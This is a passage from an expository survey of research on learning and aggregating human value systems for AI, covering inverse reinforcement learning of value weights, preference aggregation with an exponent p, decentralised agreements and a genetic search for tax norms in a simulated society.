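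Few experts could put a number like 0.57 on their preference for one route over another, so the paper suggests that they rate each trajectory on a scale. The program then computes y from the ratings. Ratings of 4 and 3 give 0.73, as do ratings of 2 and 1. This assumes that a one-point difference means the same amount everywhere on the scale, but human raters may not use the scale that way.

### Learning how much a person cares

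With the grounding in place, the program uses inverse reinforcement learning to look for one person's weights. This method finds a reward that would explain the person's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds behaviour that collects a given reward.

The program starts with random weights and uses them to combine the value scores into a single reward. It then computes a policy for that reward and calculates how often the policy would take each action in each state. If the real driver uses fuel-saving roads more often than the policy does, the program raises the weight of sustainability. It repeats this process with the new weights until the frequencies match. The policy deliberately includes some randomness, favouring actions with higher rewards without always taking the best one, so a single odd turn by the driver does not make the observed behaviour impossible under the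 policy.

The same method could in principle learn the grounding by watching someone who pursues only one value. The researchers chose comparisons instead because behaviour reveals too little about the options people reject. If someone always picks a over b and c, their choices don't show whether b is better than c.

### Two simulated tests

The method was tested in two simulated worlds. In Firefighters, an agent in a burning high-rise chooses among seven actions, such as evacuating occupants or preparing equipment. The values are professionalism (following good practice) and proximity (saving as many lives as possible whatever the danger). Roadworld uses 714 road segments from Shanghai and measures sustainability by fuel use, efficiency by travel time, and comfort by a score that favours slower roads.

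The program learned the groundings from 10,000 comparisons in Firefighters and 7,000 in Roadworld. The researchers then used several sets of weights to check whether the learned scores ranked random pairs of trajectories the same way as the true scores. The two sets of scores agreed on at least 98.7% of the pairs in Firefighters and on all of them in Roadworld, where the true scores were much simpler.

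For the second task, the researchers simulated agents with six sets of weights in Firefighters and ten in Roadworld. In Firefighters, every learned weight was within about 0.002 of the true one. In Roadworld, the learned policies reproduced the agents' routes exactly, but some of the learned weights were wrong.

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Random pairs ranked correctly |
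|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |

The researchers checked these results against the known answers but did not compare them with any rival method. The conditions were very favourable. The simulated agents fit every assumption of the method, and a formula generated the comparisons, so they contained no human error. To learn the weights, the program used the agents' complete policies, whereas in practice it would have only a limited record of what somebody did. The tests show that the method can find value systems of the kind it assumes. The researchers say it is unclear how far this carries over to real data.

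### Different weights behind the same routes

Many value systems can explain the same choices, and this general problem causes the wrong weights in Roadworld. Faster roads there also tend to save fuel, so a driver who wants to save time often takes the same route as one who wants to save fuel. The program can move weight from one value to the other without changing any route it predicts.

One choice reveals little about how a person weighs her values. Let w be the weight that the driver who took the highway gives to efficiency, and 1 - w the weight she gives to sustainability. Her choice implies only that w is below about 0.73, so she might care only about sustainability. Suppose she later picks a route that scores -1.5 for efficiency and -2.5 for sustainability over one that scores -2.0 and -1.9. This choice implies that w is above about 0.55, so the two choices together leave a fairly narrow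 range. The second choice helps because the values conflict and this time she favors efficiency. If the fastest route in a city were always the most economical one, her choices would reveal nothing about w, however many journeys she made.

The researchers accept this, requiring only that the learned weights rank the options as the person would. That is enough for a route planner as long as the city doesn't change. But suppose a driver who doesn't care about sustainability has a learned weight of 0.148 for it, as in the first row of the table, and then buys an electric car, which uses more energy at high speed. Saving energy now conflicts with saving time, so the planner may send him along slow roads. If the planner also gives reasons for its routes, it will wrongly list sustainability among his values.

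One remedy is to give people choices in which the values conflict. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* for the four principles of medical ethics that the Hospital del Mar group uses. They wrote 50 cases, each with two medically reasonable recommendations, and either choice gives up something on at least one principle. For example, a doctor may have to decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient against his will. Each recommendation has labels, hidden from the doctors, for whether it promotes, violates or does not affect each principle. The researchers then fit a statistical model to find the four weights, one per principle, that best predict a doctor's choices from the labels.

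A panel of 25 doctors, taken as a whole, gave more weight to autonomy than to justice or avoiding harm. The evidence about individuals was weaker, since only 11 doctors made choices that were incompatible with equal weights for all four principles. The other 14 may also weigh the principles unequally, but 50 answers may be too few to tell. The cases were designed to distinguish between the principles, so everyday behaviour would probably reveal less.

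### Several value systems in one society

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the same group as the 2026 method, used real choices. It looked for a small number of value systems that together represent a whole society. The data came from 388 Swiss train travellers, who each chose between two routes nine times. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains, and the researchers assumed that the values guiding the choices were time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort.

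The program learns one grounding for everybody and several sets of weights. It assigns each traveller to the set that best predicts their choices, adjusts each set to fit the people assigned to it, and repeats. Because this can get stuck on a mediocre grouping, an outer loop keeps several solutions, randomly changes some, and improves the results.

The program learns the grounding and the weights together, and the researchers give a small example of why. Suppose three routes score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.3, 0.3) on two values, and a traveller ranks them in that order. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 explain this ranking, with totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. If the program had instead scored the last route (0.3, 0.7), it would still rank the routes correctly on each value, but no weights could produce the traveller's ranking. Putting the first route above the second requires the first value to weigh more,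 while putting the second above the third requires the second value to weigh more. A grounding learned separately, from simple rankings on each value, can therefore make somebody's value system impossible to represent.

The researchers measured how many choices each version of the model matched and how well its scores agreed with the value comparisons that defined the grounding.

| Model | Choices matched | Agreement with the value comparisons |
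|---|---|---|
| Grounding first, then one set of weights | 75.0% | 100% |
| Both together, one set of weights | 80.7% | 100% |
| Both together, three sets of weights | 84.5% | 100% |
| One set of weights, comparisons enforced only loosely | 89.5% | 64% for time, 90% for cost, 95% for comfort |
| Ordinary preference learning without values | 96.4% | About 50% or lower |

With three sets of weights, about 262 travellers belonged to a group that cared almost only about comfort. Another 88 gave 70% of the weight to time and 26% to comfort, and 38 gave 89% to cost. Nobody knows the travellers' true weights, so this study could not test whether the program had recovered them. The researchers chose the number of groups, and the program always used as many as they allowed. They preferred three because the fit was better, although their own index, which rewards distinct groups that fit their members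 well, was highest for two.

The heavy weight on comfort is doubtful too. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues defined one route as more comfortable than another if it had both fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. In 28% of cases, each route was better on one of these measures, and they let the program score comfort freely. With a single set of weights, the program put all the weight on comfort, and they suspect that it exploited this freedom. Its comfort scores may therefore partly reflect whatever helped to predict the choices.

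### Choices that values do not explain

Ordinary preference learning matched 96.4% of the choices with one scoring function for all the travellers. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that people's preferences are too complex for a weighted sum of a few simple values. Some of the function's advantage over the weighted sum may come from memorisation, since the network had about 2,700 parameters for 3,492 choices and the paper reports no test on held-out choices. If the advantage is real, differences between travellers can explain little of the weighted sum's error, because a single function for everyone removes most of it. The simple form of the sum is a more likely cause. For instance, a change of trains may bother people much more on a short trip than on a long one, which a simple weighted sum would miss.

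People also act against their values, or for reasons unrelated to them. Somebody who cares about sustainability may drive because she is late, and the program will underestimate how much she cares. The 2026 method assumes that other motives matter only when the options are tied on values. Its simulated agents never act against their values, so the tests cannot show how much error this assumption causes.

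In the train data, about 23% of the group that favoured speed were travelling on business, against 9% of all travellers. The group that favoured low cost had twice the usual share of shoppers, though that is only about six people instead of three. The program had not used the purpose of the trip, so the researchers take these patterns as support for the groups. But a business traveller may choose the faster train because her employer pays, then choose the cheap one when she goes shopping on Saturday. If values hold across situations, hers are the same on both days, and the program has learned about the purpose of her trip rather than her values. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues propose separating people's goals from their values in future work. The 2026 paper suggests letting the weights vary with context and placing the value model inside a wider model of human motives.

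Chandak and colleagues cite earlier research in which doctors' decisions differed from their stated priorities, and they take this as a reason to measure decisions. But decisions on a real ward also reflect tiredness and fear of being sued. Written cases remove most of those pressures, so they measure values more cleanly but are less reliable for predicting what a doctor will do.

### Formulas from doctors' judgements

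The Hospital del Mar study collects judgements about values directly instead of inferring values from conduct. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues planned to begin with 75 real cases. Medical staff would pick out the ones where the principles might conflict, and the researchers would vary the details to produce about 150 realistic fictional cases.

Ten doctors and nurses would then complete two rounds. In the first, each would see 15 cases with the diagnosis and predict how a given treatment would change the patient's condition. In the second, each would see 45 different cases showing the patient's condition before and after the treatment, and mark each of the four principles as promoted, demoted or not affected. Three people would judge every case. The second round would leave out the diagnosis because the researchers and their medical partners expect it to be irrelevant once the patient's condition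 is known.

Thirteen facts describe the patient, including age, frailty, pain, emotional distress and the ability to wash and eat without help. An evolutionary search, which repeatedly generates and selects candidates, looks for a formula that calculates the staff's verdicts from these facts. The formulas combine the facts and whole numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and the search selects for a close fit with few operations.

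For example, suppose a treatment reduces pain by two steps and independence by one. The formula "fall in pain minus loss of independence" gives +1, meaning that the treatment benefits the patient. If the staff mark the treatment as neither promoting nor demoting beneficence, "fall in pain minus twice the loss of independence" fits better because it gives 0. A formula is easier to check than a neural network because a doctor can read it and object to the "twice". With 45 judgements from each person and 13 facts before and after treatment, many formulas may fit one person's answers equally well. The method then favours the simplest, which may not be the one the doctor has in mind.

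The published design includes the staff's own verdict among the building blocks for its formulas. A formula consisting only of that verdict would fit perfectly without defining anything, so a working version has to leave it out. For autonomy, the doctors agreed on three norms: inform patients, respect their wishes and do not pressure them. The design's three variables record whether the patient understood the instructions, was told about the options and decided freely, but not whether the staff then did what the patient wanted. A formula built on them would therefore give a perfect score to staff who treat a patient after a free and informed refusal. Justice has no variables because it depends on how other patients fare, and the researchers hope that participants' comments will suggest some.

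Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues say in their conclusion that they conducted the study, but the paper contains only the design. CORDIS's *Value-Aware Artificial Intelligence*, a European Union report on the project that supports the work, covers the period up to March 2025 and says that initial data collection had begun. In May, *Towards Automating the Design of Value-Aligned Clinical Protocols* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, 2025) proposed as a next step a program that would estimate how well each treatment can be expected to serve each principle. The program would then recommend a treatment only if no alternative did at least as well on every principle and better on at least one. That paper also contains no data, and it leaves trying the method on the hospital's protocols to future work.

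### When people dispute the labels

Even doctors who share a list of principles disagree about which principles a recommendation affects. Chandak and colleagues had eight doctors relabel their 50 cases without seeing the original labels. On average, two doctors gave the same label 59% of the time, and the doctors' labels matched the original ones 70% of the time. In 83% of the disagreements, one doctor thought a recommendation did not affect a principle and another thought it did. The doctors rarely disagreed about whether the effect was good or bad.

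Such disagreements can change the weights, so a difference in labelling can look like a difference in priorities. If one doctor thinks that holding a patient against his will violates justice, a colleague's decision to discharge the patient counts as evidence that the colleague cares about justice. The same decision provides no such evidence if the labels come from a doctor who thinks justice is irrelevant to the case.

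The train study could not detect disputes of this kind. Its method measures how well one grounding fits everybody's comparisons, and the score was a perfect 1. But the researchers never asked the travellers which route they found more comfortable or efficient. They worked out those comparisons from the features of the routes, using the same rule for everyone, so the comparisons could not conflict. If they had asked, a score well below 1 would have shown that people meant different things by "comfort".

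Both papers acknowledge that a common grounding may not exist in a multicultural society, and the 2025 study proposes learning separate meanings for separate people. This would represent each person more faithfully but make their weights hard to compare. If one volunteer understands fairness as balanced give and take and another as an even split of the work, a weight of 0.4 on fairness expresses a different priority for each.

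## Agreeing on shared priorities

A covered market needs one speed limit for its delivery robots even if its users disagree about safety. Suppose the town council asks 100 users how much weight to give safety relative to freedom of movement. Seventy answer 0.3 and thirty answer 0.9. With the scores from the earlier market example, medium speed is best for any weight between about 0.12 and 0.57, and slow speed is best above that. The council could combine the 100 answers into one shared weight, which researchers call aggregation, or bring the users together to debate the weight.

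### People first or values first

People may disagree about how well an option serves a value as well as how much the value matters. The council then has to combine scores across both values and people, and Sierra and colleagues point out that the order can change the result. Each person can first merge their own scores into one verdict, and the group then merges the verdicts. Or the group can first agree on a score for each value and then merge those scores. The two orders give the same answer if every step is a plain average, but in general they don't, because people may combine their values in different ways.

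Suppose the market considers a separate lane for robots. Ana thinks it would make the market less safe (-0.5) but easier to walk through (0.7). Ben thinks it would be safer (0.7) but harder to walk through (-0.5). Ana gives safety 90% of the weight, and Ben gives freedom of movement 90%. Ana's verdict is 0.9 × (-0.5) + 0.1 × 0.7 = -0.38, and Ben's is the same, so both oppose the lane. But if the group averages the scores for each value before applying weights, safety and freedom of movement each get 0.1. The total is then 0.1 whatever the weights, so the group approves the lane even though both members oppose it.

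The better order depends on why Ana and Ben disagree. If they disagree about how many accidents the lane would cause, averaging their estimates is sensible, and both may be wrong to oppose the lane. If they mean different things by safety, the average score doesn't match either person's view, and their own verdicts are more trustworthy.

The same choice arises when people argue instead of giving scores. *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) studies groups in which each argument appeals to a value, and a person's ranking of the values affects which arguments win. The group can merge the members' rankings or their conclusions about the arguments, and the results may conflict. The paper compares this to the discursive dilemma, a puzzle about majority votes. For example, three councillors might agree that robots should be banned only if they are dangerous and no milder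 remedy would work. One accepts both claims, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second. Each claim has a two-to-one majority, yet two of the three councillors oppose the ban.

### One number between the majority and the outlier

Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, compute the value system that is closest to everyone's. An exponent p, which the designer chooses, determines what "closest" means. For a single weight, the consensus x is the number that minimises

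U_p = ( Σᵢ cᵢ |xᵢ - x|^p )^(1/p)

where xᵢ is person i's weight and cᵢ is that person's influence, which is 1 for everybody if all count equally. For a whole value system, the sum also runs over every number in it.

With p = 1, the method minimises the sum of the gaps. Moving x up from 0.3 takes it further from 70 people and closer to only 30, so x stays at 0.3, the median answer. With p = 2, the method minimises the sum of the squared gaps, and the best x is the average, 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.48. As p grows, larger gaps count for more. When p is infinite, only the largest gap counts, so x lies halfway between the two extremes, at 0.6.

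| p | Consensus weight of safety | Sum of all gaps | Largest gap | Best robot speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 18 | 0.60 | Medium |
| 2 | 0.48 | 25.2 | 0.42 | Medium |
| Infinite | 0.60 | 30 | 0.30 | Slow |

Of these three, only the last leads to the slow limit. Values in between change the result gradually. With p = 5 the result is 0.568, which still favours medium speed, and with p = 6 it is 0.575, which favours slow.

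Lera-Leri and colleagues call the result for p = 1 utilitarian and the result for infinite p egalitarian. They connect the latter with the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a society should judge its arrangements by how they treat its worst-off members. But the person whose weights are furthest from the consensus need not be the person who fares worst. If each user scores the speeds with their own weights, the 70 give medium speed 0.57 and slow speed 0.38, while the 30 give medium 0.51 and slow 0.74. A council that wanted to raise the lowest score would therefore choose medium speed, where the lowest score is 0.51 rather than 0.38. A council that wanted to limit how much anyone loses compared with their favourite speed would choose the slow limit, where the largest loss is 0.19 rather than 0.23. Protecting a minority can mean either raising the lowest score or limiting the largest loss,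 and the distance between weights measures neither.

As a partial remedy, Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding Our Moral Values*, suggest measuring the distance between two value systems by how different the resulting decisions would be, a principle they call minimal decision divergence. A small difference in weights that changes the speed limit would then count for more than a large one that leaves it the same. Each kind of decision would need its own method, which they leave to future work.

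A group can also multiply people's satisfaction scores instead of adding them. Suppose one compromise gives two people scores of 9 and 1, and another gives them 5 and 4. The first has the higher sum (10 against 9), but the second has the higher product (20 against 9), because multiplication penalises leaving anyone with very little. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) asked people which compromises seemed right and found that they overwhelmingly preferred the product when the two rules disagreed, though the preference was weak when they saw only numbers without a chart. This is evidence about which compromises people will accept, which matters to a council, but a popular rule can still be unfair. In the market, medium speed wins under both rules.

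### Trials on survey data

Lera-Leri and colleagues tested their method on 34 European countries, treating each as one member of a society. They used two values, religiosity and permissiveness, and measured a country's preference for religiosity by the share of its citizens who said religion was important in their lives. They used other survey questions to find how religious and non-religious citizens judged adoption by same-sex couples and divorce. The method computed one consensus on these judgements and a separate one on the preference between the values, so it can have the problem that Ana and Ben illustrate.

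*Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) extended the trial to more exponents. The table gives the consensus preference for religiosity, where 0.5 means the two values matter equally.

| Influence of each country | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 3 | p infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.504 | 0.535 | 0.548 | 0.580 |
| By population | 0.444 | 0.495 | 0.521 | 0.580 |

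When populous countries such as Germany and France have more influence, Europe prefers permissiveness at p = 1 and p = 2, and religiosity from p = 3 upward. When p is infinite, the formula no longer depends on influence. The figure of 0.580 is the midpoint between Georgia, at 0.94, and the Czech Republic, at 0.22, so the other 32 countries have no effect on it.

The egalitarian consensus is also not always unique. The 2022 and 2024 papers use the same country data, but one puts the consensus of the permissive on divorce at 0.234 and the other at 0.159. With infinite p, the method minimises only the largest gap, which here concerns adoption. Any answer on divorce between about 0 and 0.32 leaves that gap unchanged, so a program may return any of them. A designer who uses this setting needs a tie-breaking rule.

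The survey is a rough source of value systems, since someone who does not care about religion is not necessarily permissive. Lera-Leri and colleagues present it only as an illustration. Their 2024 paper adds more suitable data from 795 residents of Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality. Each resident divided 100 points among six energy policies and gave reasons. An earlier method had used these answers to estimate how each resident ranked five values. For every exponent p tested from 2 to 10, cost-effectiveness came first, nature and landscape came second, and leadership, cooperation and self-determination tied for third. With infinite p, all five tied in the middle of the ranking because the extreme opinions cancelled out.

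Both ends of the scale also failed on a second question, whether a value was relevant to a policy. Residents answered yes or no, and no pair of value and policy got a majority of yes answers. The closest was leadership, which 45.2% considered relevant to a plan run by the municipality. With p = 1, the consensus was therefore that no value was relevant to any policy, and with infinite p, it was 0.5 for every pair. Only the plain average, p = 2, showed that nearly half the residents considered leadership relevant in one case and almost none did in others.

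The researchers advise decision-makers to compute the consensus for several values of the exponent p and compare the average gap with the largest. In the Dutch rankings, moving from p = 1 to infinite p cut the largest gap from 3 places to 2, while the average gap rose by up to 8%. Despite this seemingly good trade-off, the ranking at infinite p can't guide a choice between policies because everything in it ties. The researchers also warn that the same exponent can be closer to the egalitarian end for one set of data and to the utilitarian end for another, so a council can't adopt a value such as 2.5 as a general standard of fairness.

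### Several agreements without a central authority

A weight of 0.48 or 0.6 does not describe any of the 100 market users. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that a single consensus may represent no individual when people cluster around different positions, and that designers should consider several. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues considered several for the Swiss train travellers. Dividing people into more groups, up to one per person, represents them better but gives a less concise picture of the society.

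In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) let agents form such groups themselves. Each agent starts with its own scores and weights, and with a limit on how far it will let each of the two move. Two agents are linked only if the distance between them is within both agents' limits. In every round, each agent moves its scores and weights towards those of the agents linked to it and also back towards its own starting position. The pull towards the starting position weakens over the rounds, so linked agents converge. Agents drop links to others that are now too far away and may form new ones. Each connected group ends up with the one value system that maximises the sum of its members' utilities. Nobody has to collect everyone's data in one place, which matters if the values concern something private such as medical treatment.

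An agent's utility falls with the square of the distance between the agreed rating and its original rating, and falls faster for values it considers important. In the paper's example, four friends rate the safety of travelling by private car at 7, 3, 3 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 7, and give safety weights of 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4. The plain average of the ratings is 3.5. Under the paper's formula, a rating of about 3.1 maximises the sum of the utilities, because the friend who gives safety the most weight rated the car 3.

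The same feature has a large effect in the market. If all 100 users had wide enough bounds to form one group, the formula would give safety a weight of about 0.76, which is further from the majority's answer than the egalitarian midpoint is. Each person who answered 0.9 has nearly eight times the influence of someone who answered 0.3, because the formula treats people with lopsided weights as very unwilling to change them. With narrower bounds, the users would split into two groups, one keeping a weight of 0.3 and the other 0.9.

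Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on 876 participants in the Dutch energy consultation and on the European survey. They set the bounds at the quartiles of the distances between participants, and for the Dutch data also at the largest distance. As the bounds widened, the Dutch participants formed 45 groups, then 8, then 3, then 1. Many of the 45 groups contained only one person. Of the 8 groups, one ranked becoming a major energy supplier for the Netherlands first and another ranked it last. The countries in the European survey formed 11 groups, then 2, then 1. Of the 2 groups, one was mainly Eastern European countries with Italy and Portugal, and the other was mainly Western European countries.

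Individual utilities were generally higher than under the method of Lera-Leri and colleagues, especially with narrow bounds. This was partly inevitable, because smaller groups can always stay closer to their members and the comparison used the utility function that the new method maximises. The trial also did not test two of the method's advantages, since nobody asked the participants how far they would be willing to move, and every agent could contact every other one instead of only its neighbours.

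Several agreements are useful when groups can live under different rules. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that a municipality could offer different energy policies in different areas if the groups live apart. The market could run robots slowly in the morning and at medium speed in the afternoon, and let the two groups choose their hours. It can't do this with a decision that binds everybody, such as whether to widen the only entrance. For those decisions, having separate agreements only shows that the groups disagree, and somebody still has to settle the disagreement.

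### Who is counted and who tells the truth

Every method so far takes the list of participants as given. In 2023, 137,622 people voted in the Paris participatory budget, in which residents choose how to spend part of the city's money. Abia Alonso and colleagues say that this was about 6.5% of residents and that low turnout tends to favour wealthier citizens. They recommend p = 1 when turnout is high and representative, infinite p for decisions that matter greatly to a few people, such as replacing stairs with ramps, and a value in between to correct for low turnout.

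The last recommendation is doubtful. A larger exponent helps whoever is far from the middle, rich or poor, and does nothing for a group that is absent from the data. Adjusting each person's influence is more direct. If only 10 of the market's 30 safety-minded users answer the council, the average falls from 0.48 to 0.375. Counting each of those 10 three times restores the average to 0.48, but the council has to know how many people they represent.

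The voters keep changing in *Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives* (Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo, 2023). Every five seconds, a simulated traffic light polls the approaching drivers on which goal it should pursue for everyone, such as fewer stops or shorter waits. People who live beside the junction and breathe its fumes have no vote. The light then follows the majority's goal or weights the goals by their share of the vote. These two rules match the market's p = 1 and p = 2 when each person gives all their weight to one goal. Korecki and colleagues report better overall results for speeds, stops and waits. Frequent polling can also help people harmed by an earlier choice. For example, a light that minimises stops may keep one road green permanently, and the drivers stuck on the other road can vote for shorter waits.

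With p = 1, a few people can swing the consensus of an almost evenly divided group. If 51 market users answered 0.3 and 49 answered 0.9, the consensus would be 0.3, but it would jump to 0.9 if two of the 51 switched to 0.9. With p = 2, the consensus is the average, which would barely move, so p = 2 is safer for such a group.

People may also exaggerate. Liscio and colleagues warn that even one false report can change an egalitarian consensus significantly. In the market, infinite p gives safety a weight of 0.6, which leads to the slow limit. If one member of the majority falsely claimed to give safety no weight, the midpoint would move to 0.45 and restore medium speed. If a member of the minority responded by claiming a weight of 1, the consensus would be 0.5 whatever the other 98 people thought. The majority member's lie alone would change the average by only 0.003 and leave the median unchanged.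 Liscio and colleagues propose designing incentives for truthful reports and measuring how much misreporting a system can withstand. Infinite p protects outliers best, but without such safeguards it is also the easiest setting to manipulate.

When people understand a value differently, their weights for it are hard to compare, and averaging their scores can also mislead. Abia Alonso and colleagues give the example of security, which some people associate with gun control and others with owning a gun. If half the group scores gun ownership at 1 for security and the other half at -1, the average is 0, which suggests that guns have nothing to do with security, a view nobody in the group holds. The researchers suggest splitting the value into "personal security" and "public security", so that people disagree openly about which matters more. Another option is to group people by what they mean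 and compute an agreement for each group. Averaging is reasonable when the differences in meaning are small.

### Argument and negotiation

When people understand a value very differently, they may need to talk before anyone calculates a shared priority. Abia Alonso and colleagues compare calculation with discussion. A calculation is quick, gives the same result for the same input and can include people who would never attend a meeting. But it needs data to model each person's values, and it may impose an outcome that nobody agreed to. A discussion doesn't need this data, so a small town might find it cheaper to convene a citizens' panel than to run a detailed survey. It can also bring out hidden reasons and lead to voluntary compromises. But its result depends on who takes part and how they treat one another, and groups may suppress dissent or drift towards extremes.

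A discussion can also change the options, which none of these calculations can do. Suppose the thirty users who want slow robots explain that they mostly fear the ones carrying gas bottles. The traders might agree to deliver gas before opening time, and the thirty might then accept medium speed. Nobody has changed their weights, and the council no longer has to decide whether 0.48 or 0.6 is the fairer compromise. This works only if both the worried users and the traders who need the gas take part.

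The approaches also combine well. In the Delphi method, experts anonymously answer a questionnaire and revise their answers over several rounds, and the organisers then compute a final result. Anonymity reduces the pressure to agree with senior colleagues. Even a discussion that ends without agreement on priorities can help, because people may at least agree on what the words mean, which makes their weights comparable.

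Liscio and colleagues propose that software agents support this process. In their example, a citizen called Amber joins an online debate about Covid-19 rules, and her agent detects that her estimated value system differs noticeably from society's. The list of values may lack something she cares about, or the program may have misread her behaviour, so the agent asks her about specific choices, such as why she supported a certain proposal, and corrects the estimate if necessary. If a real difference remains, she and her agent can raise it with other participants and ask for a change, such as a more egalitarian exponent. Liscio and colleagues say the people affected must take part in any such adjustment and have a formal way to challenge the results. They describe this as a research programme and have not tested it.

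Deliberation can be useful even when it doesn't end in agreement. *Value Deliberation* (2020), a doctoral thesis on policymaking, argues that stakeholders with conflicting perspectives need to understand one another before they can accept a solution. It uses discussion of values to build that understanding, without requiring consensus. The market's users might still be divided between 0.3 and 0.9 after such a discussion. The council would then have to pick an exponent or a speed itself, but the losing side could see which of its reasons the council had considered.

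## Choosing rules for the whole system

Suppose the market's council has settled its priorities and wants the delivery robots to respect them. The robots belong to several companies, and the council can't read or change their software. But it runs the building, so it can set a speed limit, close an aisle at noon or charge the companies for access. Montes and Sierra recommend rules for this kind of situation.

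In *Addressing the Value Alignment Problem through Online Institutions*, Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues describe a setting that suits such rules, the online institution. This is a platform, such as Uber or Amazon, that people and programs can join and leave. The operator can't see how participants make decisions, and some participants may be incompetent or malicious. However, they can act only through the platform's interface, and an action counts only if it satisfies the rules. A ticketing site, for example, can refuse to list a ticket for resale above its original price. The operator can also add an action, such as a button for returning tickets, or give buyers information that may change their decision, such as the original price.

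This control does not extend beyond the platform. A seller can list a ticket at the permitted price and demand extra cash at the door. Noriega and colleagues want to measure alignment from the facts that the platform records, and by those facts the ticketing site would look fair. They also require a platform to fit the laws and social practices around it, so a careful designer would have to ask how people actually sell tickets.

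### Searching for the numbers

A council can compare three robot speeds by hand. When the rules contain a dozen numbers that affect one another, Montes and Sierra leave the comparison to a program. The designer first lists the variables that describe a state, then writes the norms, leaving some numbers open and giving each a permitted range, such as a tax rate between 0 and 100%. After that, the designer grounds each value as a function that scores states. A search program then looks for the normative system N (the norms with every number filled in) that has the highest alignment score:

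N* = arg max Algn(N, v)

Algn(N, v) is the average score, for value v, of the final states that simulations reach under N.

Their example is a society of 200 agents, each of whom starts with a random wealth between 0 and 100. The program ranks the agents by wealth and divides them into five groups of 40. In each round, the agents pay tax into a common fund, the fund grows by 5%, and the agents share it out again. Ten of them are evaders, who always try to avoid paying. Four norms govern each round:

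- The tax norm sets the share of their wealth that the members of each group pay (five numbers).
- The redistribution norm sets the share of the fund that each group receives and splits equally among its members (five numbers that add up to 100%).
- The detection norm sets the chance of catching an evader in any round. It can't exceed 50%, to reflect the difficulties of real tax authorities.
- The fine norm sets what a caught evader pays on top of the tax, from 0 to 100%.

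The designer cares about equality, scored with the Gini index, and fairness, scored as 2 × (the share of evaders in the poorest group) - 1. A third target multiplies the two scores. If both scores are negative, the program makes the product negative too, so that two low scores don't combine into a high one.

Montes and Sierra search with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines good solutions to make new ones. It starts with 100 random normative systems and scores each by simulating 500 paths of ten rounds. It then draws two systems at random and keeps the better one as a parent. It picks a second parent the same way and blends the two parents' numbers to produce offspring. The five best systems pass unchanged into the next generation. The search ends when a system scores above 0.9, after 500 generations, or after 50 generations without progress. Each generation requires 50,000 simulated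 paths, but the method needs no formula for how the score depends on each tax rate.

These are the rules it found. The last column shows a compromise between the two values, found by a further search. Tax rates and shares run from the poorest group to the richest.

| | For equality | For fairness | For the product | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates (%) | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 | 4, 60, 74, 33, 58 |
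| Shares of the fund (%) | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 | 3, 37, 35, 16, 9 |
| Chance of detection | 44% | 45% | 31% | 45% |
| Fine | 61% | 56% | 77% | 85% |

The rules for equality reached an alignment score of 0.95 for that value, those for fairness 0.93, and those for the product 0.66. Montes and Sierra compare them with a baseline in which nobody pays tax and wealth never changes, which scores 0.34 for equality, -0.59 for fairness and -0.22 for the product. The first two baseline scores can be checked by hand. Wealth uniformly distributed between 0 and 100 has a Gini index of one third, which gives 1 - 2/3 = 0.33. By chance, a fifth of the evaders would be in the poorest fifth, which gives 2 × 0.2 - 1 = -0.6.

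Montes and Sierra call the results optimal, but for the first two, the search stopped as soon as a system passed 0.9, so another run could stop at quite different tax rates. For the product, no system came near 0.9, and 0.66 is the best score the search had found when it stopped.

### Equal but unfair

The rules for equality take a similar share from everybody and pay out similar amounts, so wealth evens out quickly. Yet they score -0.28 for fairness, because only about 36% of the evaders end up in the poorest group, while most become the richest agents in the society.

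This follows from the size of the penalties. The paper is unclear about whether the fine is a percentage of the unpaid tax or of the evader's wealth, but the first reading fits the results better. If the fine were a percentage of wealth, a caught evader would lose most of his wealth, and few evaders could finish rich. If it is a percentage of the tax, an evader under the equality rules pays 1.61 times the tax in the 44% of rounds when he is caught and nothing in the others. He pays on average 71% of what an honest agent with the same wealth pays, and receives the same payment from the fund. Even the harshest penalties permitted, a 50% chance of detection and a 100% fine, would only make the average payments equal.

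The rules for fairness therefore work by keeping caught evaders poor. An evader caught in the fourth group owes 72% × 1.56 = 112% of his wealth, so he loses everything and drops into the poorest group. That group pays almost no tax, but it receives only 2% of the fund, against 42% for the middle group, so he can't climb out. With a 45% chance of detection in each round, only about one evader in 400 would avoid detection for all ten rounds.

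Honest agents also get stuck in the poorest group. That group always has 40 members, so even when it includes all ten evaders, the other 30 have paid their taxes. Montes and Sierra acknowledge that these rules impoverish many law-abiding agents, which the fairness score doesn't measure.

### Looking for a compromise

Montes and Sierra define the compatibility of a group of values under one set of rules as the lowest alignment score among those values. They also search for the rules that maximize this score, which are the compromise in the table above.

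| Rules | Equality | Fairness | Product | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
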